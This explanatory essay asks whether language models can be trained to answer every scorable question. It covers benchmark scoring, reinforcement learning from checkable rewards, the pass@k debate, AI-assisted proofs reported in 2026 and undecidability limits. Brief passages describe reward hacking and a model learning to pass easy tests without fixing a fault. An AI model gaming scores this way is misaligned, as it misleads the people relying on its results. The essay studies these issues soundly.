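# Can language models be trained to answer every question a benchmark can pose, and what would still differ from human intelligence?

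## The claim, and what makes a question benchmarkable

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Since the mid-2020s, some researchers have argued for all or part of the claim that developers can train a model to answer any question whose answer they can score, that models that answer all such questions would have large economic effects, and that the intelligence of those models would still differ in kind from a person's.

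In pretraining, a training program adjusts a language model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting each next piece of an enormous body of text. This gives the model broad knowledge but no particular tendency to answer questions well, which comes from later training. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, describes the main methods of later training in a conversation with James Manyika of Google, *Learning Abstractions* (2026). Experts can write good answers for the model to imitate. People can also rate the model's outputs, and training then favours the kind they rated highly. If the outputs are programs or mathematical proofs, a computer can run or check them. This allows reinforcement learning from checkable rewards, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model based on the scores. A grader is anything that scores an answer,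 such as an answer key, a program that runs tests, a proof checker, a person or another model.

An AI agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. It runs a command or opens a web page, reads the result, and chooses the next step, sometimes for hours. Because agents can attempt whole jobs, researchers measure how long a job they can complete. The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a human expert needs. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may take ten minutes or a day.

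### From a question to a score

Here is an invented question typical of school arithmetic tests. A warehouse packs 18 boxes on each pallet, and a customer orders 400 boxes. How many pallets does the order need?

The test's builders store the answer, 23, in a key hidden from the model. A script sends the model the question and tells it to put the final number on the last line. The model writes some working (400 divided by 18 is about 22.2), then gives its answer. A second script extracts the final number and compares it with the key. The model earns a point for 23 and nothing for 22, which comes from rounding the wrong way. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so testers often repeat each question and average the results. Three right answers in four runs score 0.75. The average over all the questions, perhaps several hundred, is the percentage a company publishes when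 it launches a model.

Even an item this simple can produce a misleading score. If the model ends with "23 pallets, of which 22 are full", a poorly written scoring script may extract the 22 and mark a correct answer wrong. The answer key may also be wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, cites a review that found invalid questions in all nine of the widely used benchmarks it covered. The question, or a close copy of it, may also be in the model's training data. This is called contamination, and it inflates scores because the model can recall an answer without working it out. One defence is a held-out test, whose questions or answers the organisers keep from the model's developers.

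Benchmarks also become saturated over time, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

### Three claims that can come apart

The claim has three parts: trainability, economic effect and remaining difference. Trainability is the claim that models can be trained to answer every scorable question, so a single such question that no training could teach them to answer would refute it. Economic effect is a conditional claim about what would follow if models could answer all these questions. Remaining difference is a comparison of models with people. Any one of the three can be true while the other two are false.

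Training a model to answer every question that anyone can score might barely change the economy if high scores did not carry over to paid work. Reiter (2025) argues in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* that models can and do solve benchmarks in ways that do not predict real-world usefulness. One way is contamination, and another is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task the test's designers intended. Perfect scores also would not prove a lasting difference from people, because a machine that learned exactly as a person does could get them too.

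If training fails on some scorable questions, such as those asking for proofs that exist but that no search ever reaches, the economic effect claim could still be true, because it concerns only what complete success would bring. A model that handled ordinary bookkeeping and programming would change a great deal even without those proofs, and it might reason much as its users do.

An old example shows the remaining difference from human intelligence on its own. LeCun points out to Manyika that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. The gadget plays nothing like a person, but it can't answer any other question, and no economy has ever depended on it.

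Evidence for one part therefore does not transfer to the others without further argument. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) argues, for example, that benchmarks have built-in limitations and that rapid gains on them do not establish equally rapid gains in general ability. What difference remains also depends on how one defines intelligence. Many people would call a system generally intelligent if it could do nearly all remote office work, however it had learned to do so. François Chollet, the AI researcher who defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, could disagree with them even if he accepted all the same test results.

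### Who has claimed what

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) comes closest to stating the whole claim. The foundation runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, designed by Chollet to be easy for people and hard for AI. The foundation holds that current reasoning models make automation possible in any domain where the underlying model knows enough about the domain and the domain provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. It takes it as widely recognised that agents will transform software engineering "and eventually most of the economy". It also holds that reasoning models fall short of human-level general intelligence, partly because their reasoning depends on what they know about a domain in a way that human reasoning does not.

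All three parts of the claim are present, but the part about trainability is weaker than "every question", because it also requires knowledge of the domain and the foundation describes many applications as too expensive or impractical for now. ARC Prize (2025) had proposed the same two conditions some months earlier, in a review of its annual contest. It called the domains that meet them "reliably automatable" with no new science, but added that many automatable problems, if not most, cost more to automate than society is willing to pay. It expected existing technology to take another five to ten years to spread.

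The AI researcher Jason Wei makes the boldest version of the trainability claim. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, he proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify, and that AI will eventually master every solvable task whose answers are easy to check. He therefore expects a "jagged edge", with AI much stronger on checkable tasks than on others. This forecast of uneven ability does not commit him to a difference in kind, and he does not estimate what the economy as a whole would gain.

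Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, connects trainability to jobs. In *Verifiability*, he writes that the computers of the 1980s automated work that people could specify as explicit rules, while training automates work that people can verify. On this account, creative and strategic tasks lag, as do tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense. Karpathy seems to regard the lag as temporary. According to Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he thinks everything can eventually be automated and that verifiability mainly determines the order.

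Others address only the economic effect. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 429*, discusses a benchmark that covers about 44 occupations, and treats such tests as a measure of how readily AI systems could fit into those jobs. Cunningham (2026), in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, distinguishes models that make existing human knowledge cheaper to share from models that create knowledge, a difference that bears on how large the economic effect could be. Cunningham notes that when human judgement is the standard in training, models reach the limits of human expertise and rarely pass them. A proof checker imposes no such limit, because it can confirm a proof that no person had thought of.

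Chollet has argued the longest that a difference would remain. His 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, is headed "They're confusing skill and intelligence" and also discusses whether automating most jobs would require human-level general intelligence. In a later talk, reported in The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, he contrasted two traditions. One, which he traces to Marvin Minsky, aims to automate tasks that people already do and focuses on economic impact. The other, from John McCarthy, concerns problems the machine has not been prepared for, and Chollet uses the word intelligence only for that. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a related point in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, where she observes that having one skill often predicts having similar skills in people, but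 not in AI.

LeCun doubts that models can be trained to answer every question. He says that the number of questions is infinite and that the cost of training for them becomes ridiculous as the range widens, so there will always be some question the model wasn't prepared for and gets wrong. He was talking about training on answers that experts write, which is the expensive kind. His objection is weaker where a computer does the grading.

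*A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025), a forum post from March of that year, accepts part of the trainability claim but rejects most of the economic effect. Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning to produce reliable tools for some fixed tasks, with little carry-over beyond domains where checking is easy. Ruthenis also predicted that language models would be used throughout the economy by the 2030s, but only as tools, and added that if mathematics were solved, that might invalidate the rest of the predictions.

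One reader replied that language models quickly solve benchmarks that are easy to check, while hard-to-check ones go unused. This exposes a weakness in one of Wei's arguments. Wei supports his law by observing that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. But he also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. If so, famous benchmarks are a sample selected for being easy to verify. They can show that training works where checking is easy, but they provide very little evidence about other tasks.

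### Four conditions

A benchmarkable question is a question or task that someone can pose repeatedly and score reliably without using too many resources. Time is one of those resources, but waiting time should be a separate condition.

**The task is repeatable.** Testers can return everything to the starting point and try again with the same question or a close variant. Karpathy calls such a task "resettable". Stanford HAI gives physical work as a hard case because surroundings are unpredictable, hardware varies, and there may be many valid ways to do the job.

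**The grader is reliable.** Competent people agree on what a good answer is, and the score follows the quality of the answer closely.

**The cost is tolerable.** This depends on the purpose, because a question can be cheap enough for testing but much too expensive for training. If an expert charges $50 to mark one answer, marking 200 answers to compare two models costs $10,000, which a company can easily pay. Marking a million attempts in a training run would cost $50 million.

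**The result arrives soon enough.** Wei wants each answer to be checkable within a few seconds. His counterexample is a new diet. Anyone can propose one in a sentence, but it takes years to find out whether it benefits the general population.

Wei also sets the condition that graders can rank answers from better to worse, not just pass or fail them. This helps training, but a benchmark doesn't need it, because averaging pass-or-fail marks over many attempts also gives a graded score.

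People can move a question along this scale by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics contest or thorough tests for a piece of software. The table shows where five tasks fall after ordinary preparation.

| Task | Repeatable? | Grader | Cost of one score | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sum | Yes, with endless variants | Answer key | Almost nothing | Under a second |
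| A software fix | Yes, from a saved copy of the code | Program that runs tests | Low, once the tests exist | Seconds to minutes |
| A formal proof | Yes | Proof checker | Low, once the theorem is in formal language | Usually seconds to minutes |
| A business strategy | Barely, since the market moves on | Profit, mixed with luck | A company's money | Years |
| A research direction | Barely, since the field moves on | Later opinion among researchers | Years of salaries | Years or decades |

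The sum meets every condition, but only because a calculator can supply the answer key. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers by hand takes about as long as adding them.

The grader for the software fix checks only what its tests cover, so a patch can pass every test and still leave the fault in place for some input that nobody thought to include. The proof checker is stricter because it examines each logical step, and a proof that passes does establish the theorem as written. A person usually still has to judge whether the formal wording captures what the mathematician meant.

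A question about business strategy meets almost none of the conditions for a benchmark. A company cannot repeat the same year with a different plan, and a good plan can lose money in a bad year. A panel of executives could grade written strategies instead. That benchmark would be workable, but it would measure what executives find convincing, which may not be what earns a profit.

Choosing a research direction is even harder to benchmark. A mathematician can run a finished proof through a checker and know within minutes whether it holds, but no checker can determine whether the conjecture was worth years of work. Ruthenis similarly doubts that checking conjectures faster would bring about fundamental shifts, even in mathematics, because producing such a shift is not an easily verifiable task.

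## How a question with a checkable answer becomes training

In reinforcement learning from checkable rewards, the model attempts a batch of questions, training adjusts it based on the graded attempts, the adjusted model attempts the next batch, and so on.

### The training loop

Developers start by collecting questions, each with a stored answer or a program that can check answers. The model attempts each question several times, and its attempts differ because it picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual reward for mathematics, which is 1 if the final answer matches the stored one and 0 otherwise.

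A widely used method then compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same question. The result is a number that researchers call the advantage, and *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) gives the formula:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The group is the set of attempts at one question, and the standard deviation measures how much their rewards vary. Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the change is larger the further the advantage is from zero.

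Suppose a model attempts the pallet question from the previous section eight times. It gives the correct answer, 23, twice and answers 22 the other six times. The mean reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73. Each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The table shows how these numbers change with the number of correct attempts.

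| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training therefore strongly reinforces a correct answer to a question the model usually gets wrong, while a question it always answers correctly no longer changes the model. A training run repeats this process many times. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports one set of experiments in which each batch held 128 questions with eight attempts at each, so the grader scored 1,024 answers per batch.

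The grader usually doesn't score the reasoning. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a model rewarded only for a correct final answer and for following the required format. The rewards didn't prescribe a method, and the model developed behaviors such as checking its own work. The drawback is that every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so when an attempt reaches the correct answer, training also reinforces any unnecessary steps in it.

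Training a model to imitate worked solutions is simpler than reinforcement learning. An expert or a stronger model writes a solution, and training raises the probability of each token in it. The model can learn this way even from questions it always gets wrong, because it is given a successful attempt. But someone has to produce the solutions, and the model learns the particular methods they use. With reinforcement learning from checkable rewards, developers only need a way to check the result, and the model may reach it by a method that nobody has written down.

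### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Cai, Fang and colleagues point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that this happens most often with questions just beyond a model's current ability, which are the ones it most needs to learn from.

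The problem is severe even when success is possible. If a model solves a question once in every 1,000 attempts, the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%, so the model learns nothing from more than 98% of the groups.

Making more attempts helps. With 256 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 23%, but each group takes 16 times as much computation. Yue and colleagues tried a smaller increase, from 8 attempts per question to 32, and found that it only slightly widened the range of problems the model could solve.

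Developers can also begin with easier questions and move to harder ones as the model improves. Cai and colleagues sorted their training problems by how many attempts a model needed to answer correctly, up to a limit of 256. They chose a mix hard enough to be useful but easy enough that many groups would contain a correct answer. They sorted the problems again after each round of training.

Partial credit works when a task has parts that a grader can score separately. If a software fix must pass 20 tests, an attempt that passes seven can earn 0.35. Failed attempts can then earn different rewards, so the model can learn from the better ones. But the model may learn to pass the easy tests and never fix the fault.

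Training can combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Before a round of reinforcement learning, Cai and colleagues had a stronger model write solutions to 20 problems near the limit of a weaker model's ability, then trained the weaker model to imitate those solutions. They wanted the weaker model to succeed just often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further.

Help of this kind does not always carry over to new questions. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on physics problems. For problems the model almost never solved, Yang tried five ways of supplying the physical setup, such as which principle applies. The help changed the model's behaviour during training, but Yang could not show that it led to better results on new problems than ordinary reinforcement learning. This was one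 small training run, so a larger one might turn out differently.

### The verifier's law

This loop fits Wei's verifier's law well. Under that law, the easier a task's answers are to check, the easier it is to train a model on the task. His five conditions are that people agree on what counts as a good answer, checks are fast, checks are accurate, answers can be ranked from better to worse, and many answers can be checked at once.

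Speed and scale determine how many attempts a developer can grade. Agreement and accuracy matter because a faulty grader rewards wrong answers, which trains the model to give them. Ranking gives the model something to learn from when every attempt falls short.

All five conditions describe the task and its grader, but the training loop depends just as much on how often the model already succeeds. Suppose a model is trained to guess a random 20-character password. A login page checks each guess quickly, objectively and accurately, and a computer could check huge numbers of guesses. But the page rejects a password with one wrong character just as it rejects a completely wrong one, and the model would practically never guess correctly, so it would have nothing to learn from.

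Formal mathematics took a long time to fit the law. Proof checkers are decades older than large language models and met nearly all of Wei's conditions from the start, but they became useful for training only once pretraining had produced models that could sometimes write a valid proof.

The evidence from physics is less favourable. Yang tested five models that already wrote long chains of reasoning. When they finished an answer, they were right on 85–91% of problems in MATH-500, a standard mathematics benchmark, but on only 21–56% of the physics problems. A script can check the final answer in both subjects, but such models practise much more on mathematics, which may partly explain the difference. Yet when Yang trained the 8-billion-parameter model directly on physics, its main gain on new problems was finishing more often within the length limit, and its finished answers were no more accurate.

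A model may also improve its score without learning the intended skill. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cites research on combinatorial optimisation problems, such as finding the best order for a set of deliveries. Computers can easily score answers to these problems, but the research found that gains from training can come from superficial rules of thumb.

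These cases don't refute Wei's prediction that AI will eventually master every solvable task that is easy to check. The prediction is hard to refute because it has no deadline and excludes tasks that turn out to be unsolvable. The claim that ease of training is proportional to ease of checking is easier to test, and physics is evidence against it. Tasks that are easy to check are good candidates for training, but how quickly training works also depends on what the model can already do.

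### New ability or better reliability?

If the loop can only strengthen successes that the model already produces, it may never teach the model anything new. Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing models before reinforcement learning, called base models, with the same models after it. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 shows how many problems the model can solve when given 256 tries.

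Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than their base models with one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one training run, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the success rate with 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. The base models were also fairly likely to write the solutions that the trained models produced. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but had left them unable to solve some of those problems.

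Lucky guesses can inflate this measure. Every answer in the AIME, an American mathematics contest that many of these studies use, is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone guessing blindly 256 times would get about 23% of the problems right at least once. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) gives a similar warning about tasks with few possible answers. Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest problems in an easier mathematics benchmark. For 24 of the 25 that the base model had solved, at least one solution contained sound reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests, so luck doesn't explain the whole result.

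*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) summarises two replies that reached the opposite conclusion. Wen and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that reinforcement learning extended what the base model could do. Liu and colleagues trained for much longer than usual and reported strategies the base model could not reach. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, the longer training kept expanding the range of solvable problems on some hard programming and unfamiliar tasks, but plateaued on others.

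Both sides may be partly right, because an overall score can hide gains on some problems and losses on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but the model stopped solving a larger number, so the overall score fell. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the losses come mainly from problems that the base model rarely solves. With few attempts per question, training can easily miss those rare successes and make them even rarer.

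The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on what the model learned earlier. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to partly pretrained models, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When the models first imitated solutions to the same questions, the imitation produced most of the gain in pass@32, and reinforcement learning then slightly reduced pass@32. *KARL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning helped search agents solve tasks they had never solved before.

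Cai and colleagues report the largest expansion. Their combination of sorted problems and a few demonstrations raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases, a base model had failed to solve a test problem within 256 attempts, and 226 of those failures became successes. But some of the starting scores look suspiciously low. One base model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored 15.2% on MATH-500 with one attempt, while Yang's smaller models, several of them closely related, got at least 85% of their finished answers right. Many of the base model's answers may have been cut short or wrongly formatted, in which case part of the improvement came from fixing those problems.

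Yang's main experiment addresses this problem by comparing 20 published models with their base models, using eight attempts per problem and fixed limits on answer length. It divides each gain in accuracy into three parts. Finishing means giving an answer before reaching the length limit. Reliability means getting finished answers right more often. Reach covers gains on problems that the base model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the cases where the trained model failed and the base model succeeded.

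When the length limit was short, 82% of the change came from finishing answers within it. On problems where the trained models had the clearest advantage at the shortest limit, they scored 68% and the base models 44%. With 16 times as much space, the base models scored 80%. Where the base models already had enough room, training mostly made them more reliable. Solving problems beyond the base models' reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only about five (3.5%) held up on closer inspection. The base models had already learned from stronger models' solutions, which is one reason to expect little expansion in what they could solve.

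*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces most of a small model's improvement from reinforcement learning to a small share of its tokens. Training had raised the model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different tokens. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%. The substitutions had large effects on the text that followed, and the answers became nearly twice as long. Given 256 attempts, the two models combined solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone.

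Some of the evidence is much weaker than its presentation suggests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its result "decisive", but it tested 30 problems, and the fall in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633 is a difference of one problem.

The experiments suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly improves reliability, at least in models of up to 32 billion parameters, the largest size that Yue and Yang tested. Leading companies train larger models for longer, and outside researchers cannot repeat those runs. The experiments that found new ability usually trained for longer, started earlier, added demonstrations or let the model use tools.

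The distinction also becomes less clear for long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 37% of the time. Its steps have only become more reliable, but in practice the model can now do something it couldn't before.

### Proofs that nobody had written

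Most of the training described so far uses stored answers, so someone must already know the solution to each question. *Rethinking verifiability* distinguishes these questions from problems that come with a way to check answers, such as a programming task with a complete set of tests. Formal mathematics belongs to the second group because a proof checker needs only the theorem and a proposed proof, both written in a formal language such as Lean.

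In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced proofs of this kind for two of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The first concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it.

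The second was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. Nobody had to read all of it. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

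Those independent checks mattered because proof checkers can have bugs too. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) had described a bug in Lean that made it accept a bogus proof. The bug affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile Alpöge's code (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Separately written checkers would be unlikely to share that bug.

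These results show what AI can achieve with an exact grader and no answer key, but they don't show that training alone achieved it. Training permanently changes the model before anyone gives it the problem. Search happens when someone uses the model, and consists of making many attempts, checking them and building on the best. A model can solve a problem this way without further training.

OpenAI's result depended on both training and search. OpenAI had been training the model since August 28 and described it as far more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Partway through the effort, it switched to a version that had trained for longer. In the search, the agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens, as much text as 20 million of the contest answers in Zhang's experiment. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's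 *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

The agents built on one another's work. A smaller team of nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without friction, and OpenAI gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Its staff also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect useful ideas from different groups and pass them on. This resembles the training remedies of starting with easier problems and giving partial credit, but the progress went into the agents' instructions and did not change the model's parameters.

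The proof also relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had worked with Alpöge on closely related problems, appeared to suggest that OpenAI might have benefited from work the two had done using its models. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw that work before its release. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

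OpenAI could measure what training contributed by giving an older model the same instructions, computing budget and number of agents. It could measure what search contributed by seeing how far the new model gets in a single attempt. Its announcement reports neither test.

Credit for the Riemann proof is no easier to divide between Claude and Alpöge. Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis in August, although Anthropic reported that the attempt produced a new result on a related question. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge describes choosing the direction by combining two ideas from a simpler setting. Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. The success therefore also depended on a person's judgement about where to look.

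A third project needed much less human direction. According to Anthropic's report, Claude agents produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days in August, and people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. But mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so the agents could build on earlier work.

Without a reliable checker, a model that finds the right answer once in 1,000 attempts is almost useless, because nobody can tell which attempt is right. With a proof checker, a user can run all 1,000 attempts and keep the one that passes. In that case, training that improves the first attempt but eliminates rare solutions could do more harm than good. Developers can also use a newly found proof as a demonstration when training the next model.

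Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about the dangers of AI, concluded from the Riemann proof that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". The mathematical results are strong evidence that this is true of tasks that share the advantages of formal proof. A checker can examine each step of a proof separately, so agents can confirm one part before finishing the rest. They can also make millions of attempts without waiting for anything outside the computer. A clinical trial can also give a definite answer, but each attempt involves patients and may take years.

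## What "every question" can mean, and where correct answers run out

The claim that developers can train models to answer every scorable question has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is that for any given benchmark, developers can train a model to pass it, possibly a different one each time. The strong reading is that developers can train a single model to pass every benchmark, including those nobody has written yet.

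Suppose a model can memorise 1,000 phone numbers, and ten towns each have a phone book listing 1,000 numbers. Developers can train a model to memorise any one of the books, but no model of that size can memorise two. A model ten times as large could memorise all ten, but not an eleventh as well. So some model can be trained to memorise any given phone book, as the weak reading claims, but no single model, however large, can memorise every possible phone book, as the strong reading requires.

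Phone numbers are an extreme case, because knowing one doesn't help a model guess another. Addition is the opposite extreme, since a model that has learned the method can do sums it has never seen. How close one model can come to passing everything depends on how many questions it can answer with methods it has learned. LeCun's objection, that there will always be some question a model isn't prepared for, applies to the strong reading. ARC Prize's two conditions, knowledge of a domain and exact feedback, concern one domain at a time, so they support only the weak reading.

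### Tests that a model can memorise

The weak reading is almost trivially true of a fixed test with known answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. A program that looked up each question in a file of answers would get full marks but could not answer any other question.

But somebody has to know the answers before anyone can put them in a file. For an open yes-or-no question in mathematics, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" would pass the test, but developers have no way to tell which.

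Test builders can prevent memorisation by generating new questions. *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) does this with fourteen families of mathematical construction problems, where the task is to build an object with stated properties. Changing a number in a problem makes the problem larger, so no file could hold the answers for every size. A program checks that the object is valid and compares its quality with a published result. A construction that beats the published record scores above 1, and the score has no maximum, so it isn't clear what passing this benchmark would mean. Zhang tested nine models on 69 problems, and none beat any of the 30 published records in the set.

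### Tests built from a model's mistakes

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam tried each proposed question on several leading models before accepting it. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed, and expert reviewers and organisers cut these to 2,500. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), three well-known models scored between 2.7% and 8% when the test came out. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores were partly by design.

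A filter like this can give any imperfect model a score of zero. If a model answers 9,000 of 10,000 candidate questions correctly, the filter can keep only the 1,000 it missed. Developers can then train a better model that passes this test, and someone can build another test from that model's mistakes. So every test may have some model that passes it, as the weak reading requires, even though no fallible model passes every test, as the strong reading requires.

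The opposite approach to choosing questions gives very different scores. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for the hardest problems they could devise in their areas of theoretical physics, with unpublished answers that a program could check. The researchers kept problems even if AI could solve them. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of the 50.

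The problem it missed was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve, and none of the five agents solved it. Chandra and colleagues note that it should be possible to write more problems of this kind. On a test made only of such problems, the same agent might score near zero in the same subject.

Even a model that knew everything would get some questions wrong. For example, model A can't correctly answer "Will model A answer no to this question?" with yes or no. If it answers yes, it hasn't answered no, so the correct answer was no. If it answers no, the correct answer was yes. A script can score the reply, and any other model that has seen it can answer the question correctly. The strong reading is therefore false if taken literally, though this matters little in practice.

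### Questions with no general method

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing used a similar trick to prove a much more important limit, that no general method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever. This is the halting problem, and mathematicians call such problems undecidable.

The proof starts by assuming that a program H can always correctly determine whether a program stops on a given input. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D. D takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. D stops if H outputs "runs forever", and otherwise it keeps running forever. When D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs. H is wrong about D, so no program can do what H was assumed to do.

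The theorem does not rule out determining whether a particular program stops. For example, a short program can search for whole numbers that violate Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it finds any. Mathematicians have proved that it will never stop, but the proof took more than 350 years to find. If a program does stop, running it long enough will confirm that, but running it cannot confirm that it never will.

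Undecidability does not rule out the weak reading. A benchmark of halting questions needs an answer key, so it can include only programs whose behaviour someone has already worked out, and a file of answers would pass any finite list of those. The strong reading fails, even for a model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure and never gives a wrong answer. If H is that model, either "stops" or "runs forever" would be a wrong answer about D, so H must abstain, and D runs forever. Someone who knows that the model never errs can add this question to a test with "runs forever" as the key.

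Other questions have a method that takes far too long. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking a model to decrypt a message without the key. A tester can encrypt a random message, keep the original as the answer and produce endless variants with almost no effort. The task meets all four conditions for a benchmarkable question, yet cryptographers design ciphers so that nobody can do it. The security of everyday ciphers rests on unproven assumptions, so the task is not quite a proven counterexample to the trainability claim.

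Coin flips provide one that needs no such assumption. A tester flips 100 coins in a closed room and asks how each one landed. The answer key is exact, scoring is easy, and the tester can repeat the test all day. Every model will average 50%, and no training will change that. So developers cannot train a model to answer every question whose answer they can score. Wei's prediction avoids this problem because it covers only solvable tasks. A question is solvable only if the question itself, the training data or the model's tools contain enough information to determine the answer.

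### Facts with no pattern

A stranger's birthday is arbitrary, so a model can't work it out by reasoning, but the date may have appeared in its training data. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often a base model, which has only been pretrained, will get such facts wrong.

The limit depends on the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples. Say the training data consists of ten examples about birthdays, with three about Ada, three about Ben, two about Cara, one about Dev and one about Eli. Only Dev's and Eli's birthdays appear exactly once, so the singleton rate is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%.

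The model might well remember Dev's and Eli's birthdays, but singletons matter because they indicate how much the model has not seen. If a fifth of the examples are singletons, then roughly a fifth of future questions will probably be about someone who never appeared. Turing also devised this method of estimation. For people who never appeared, a model that names a date has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

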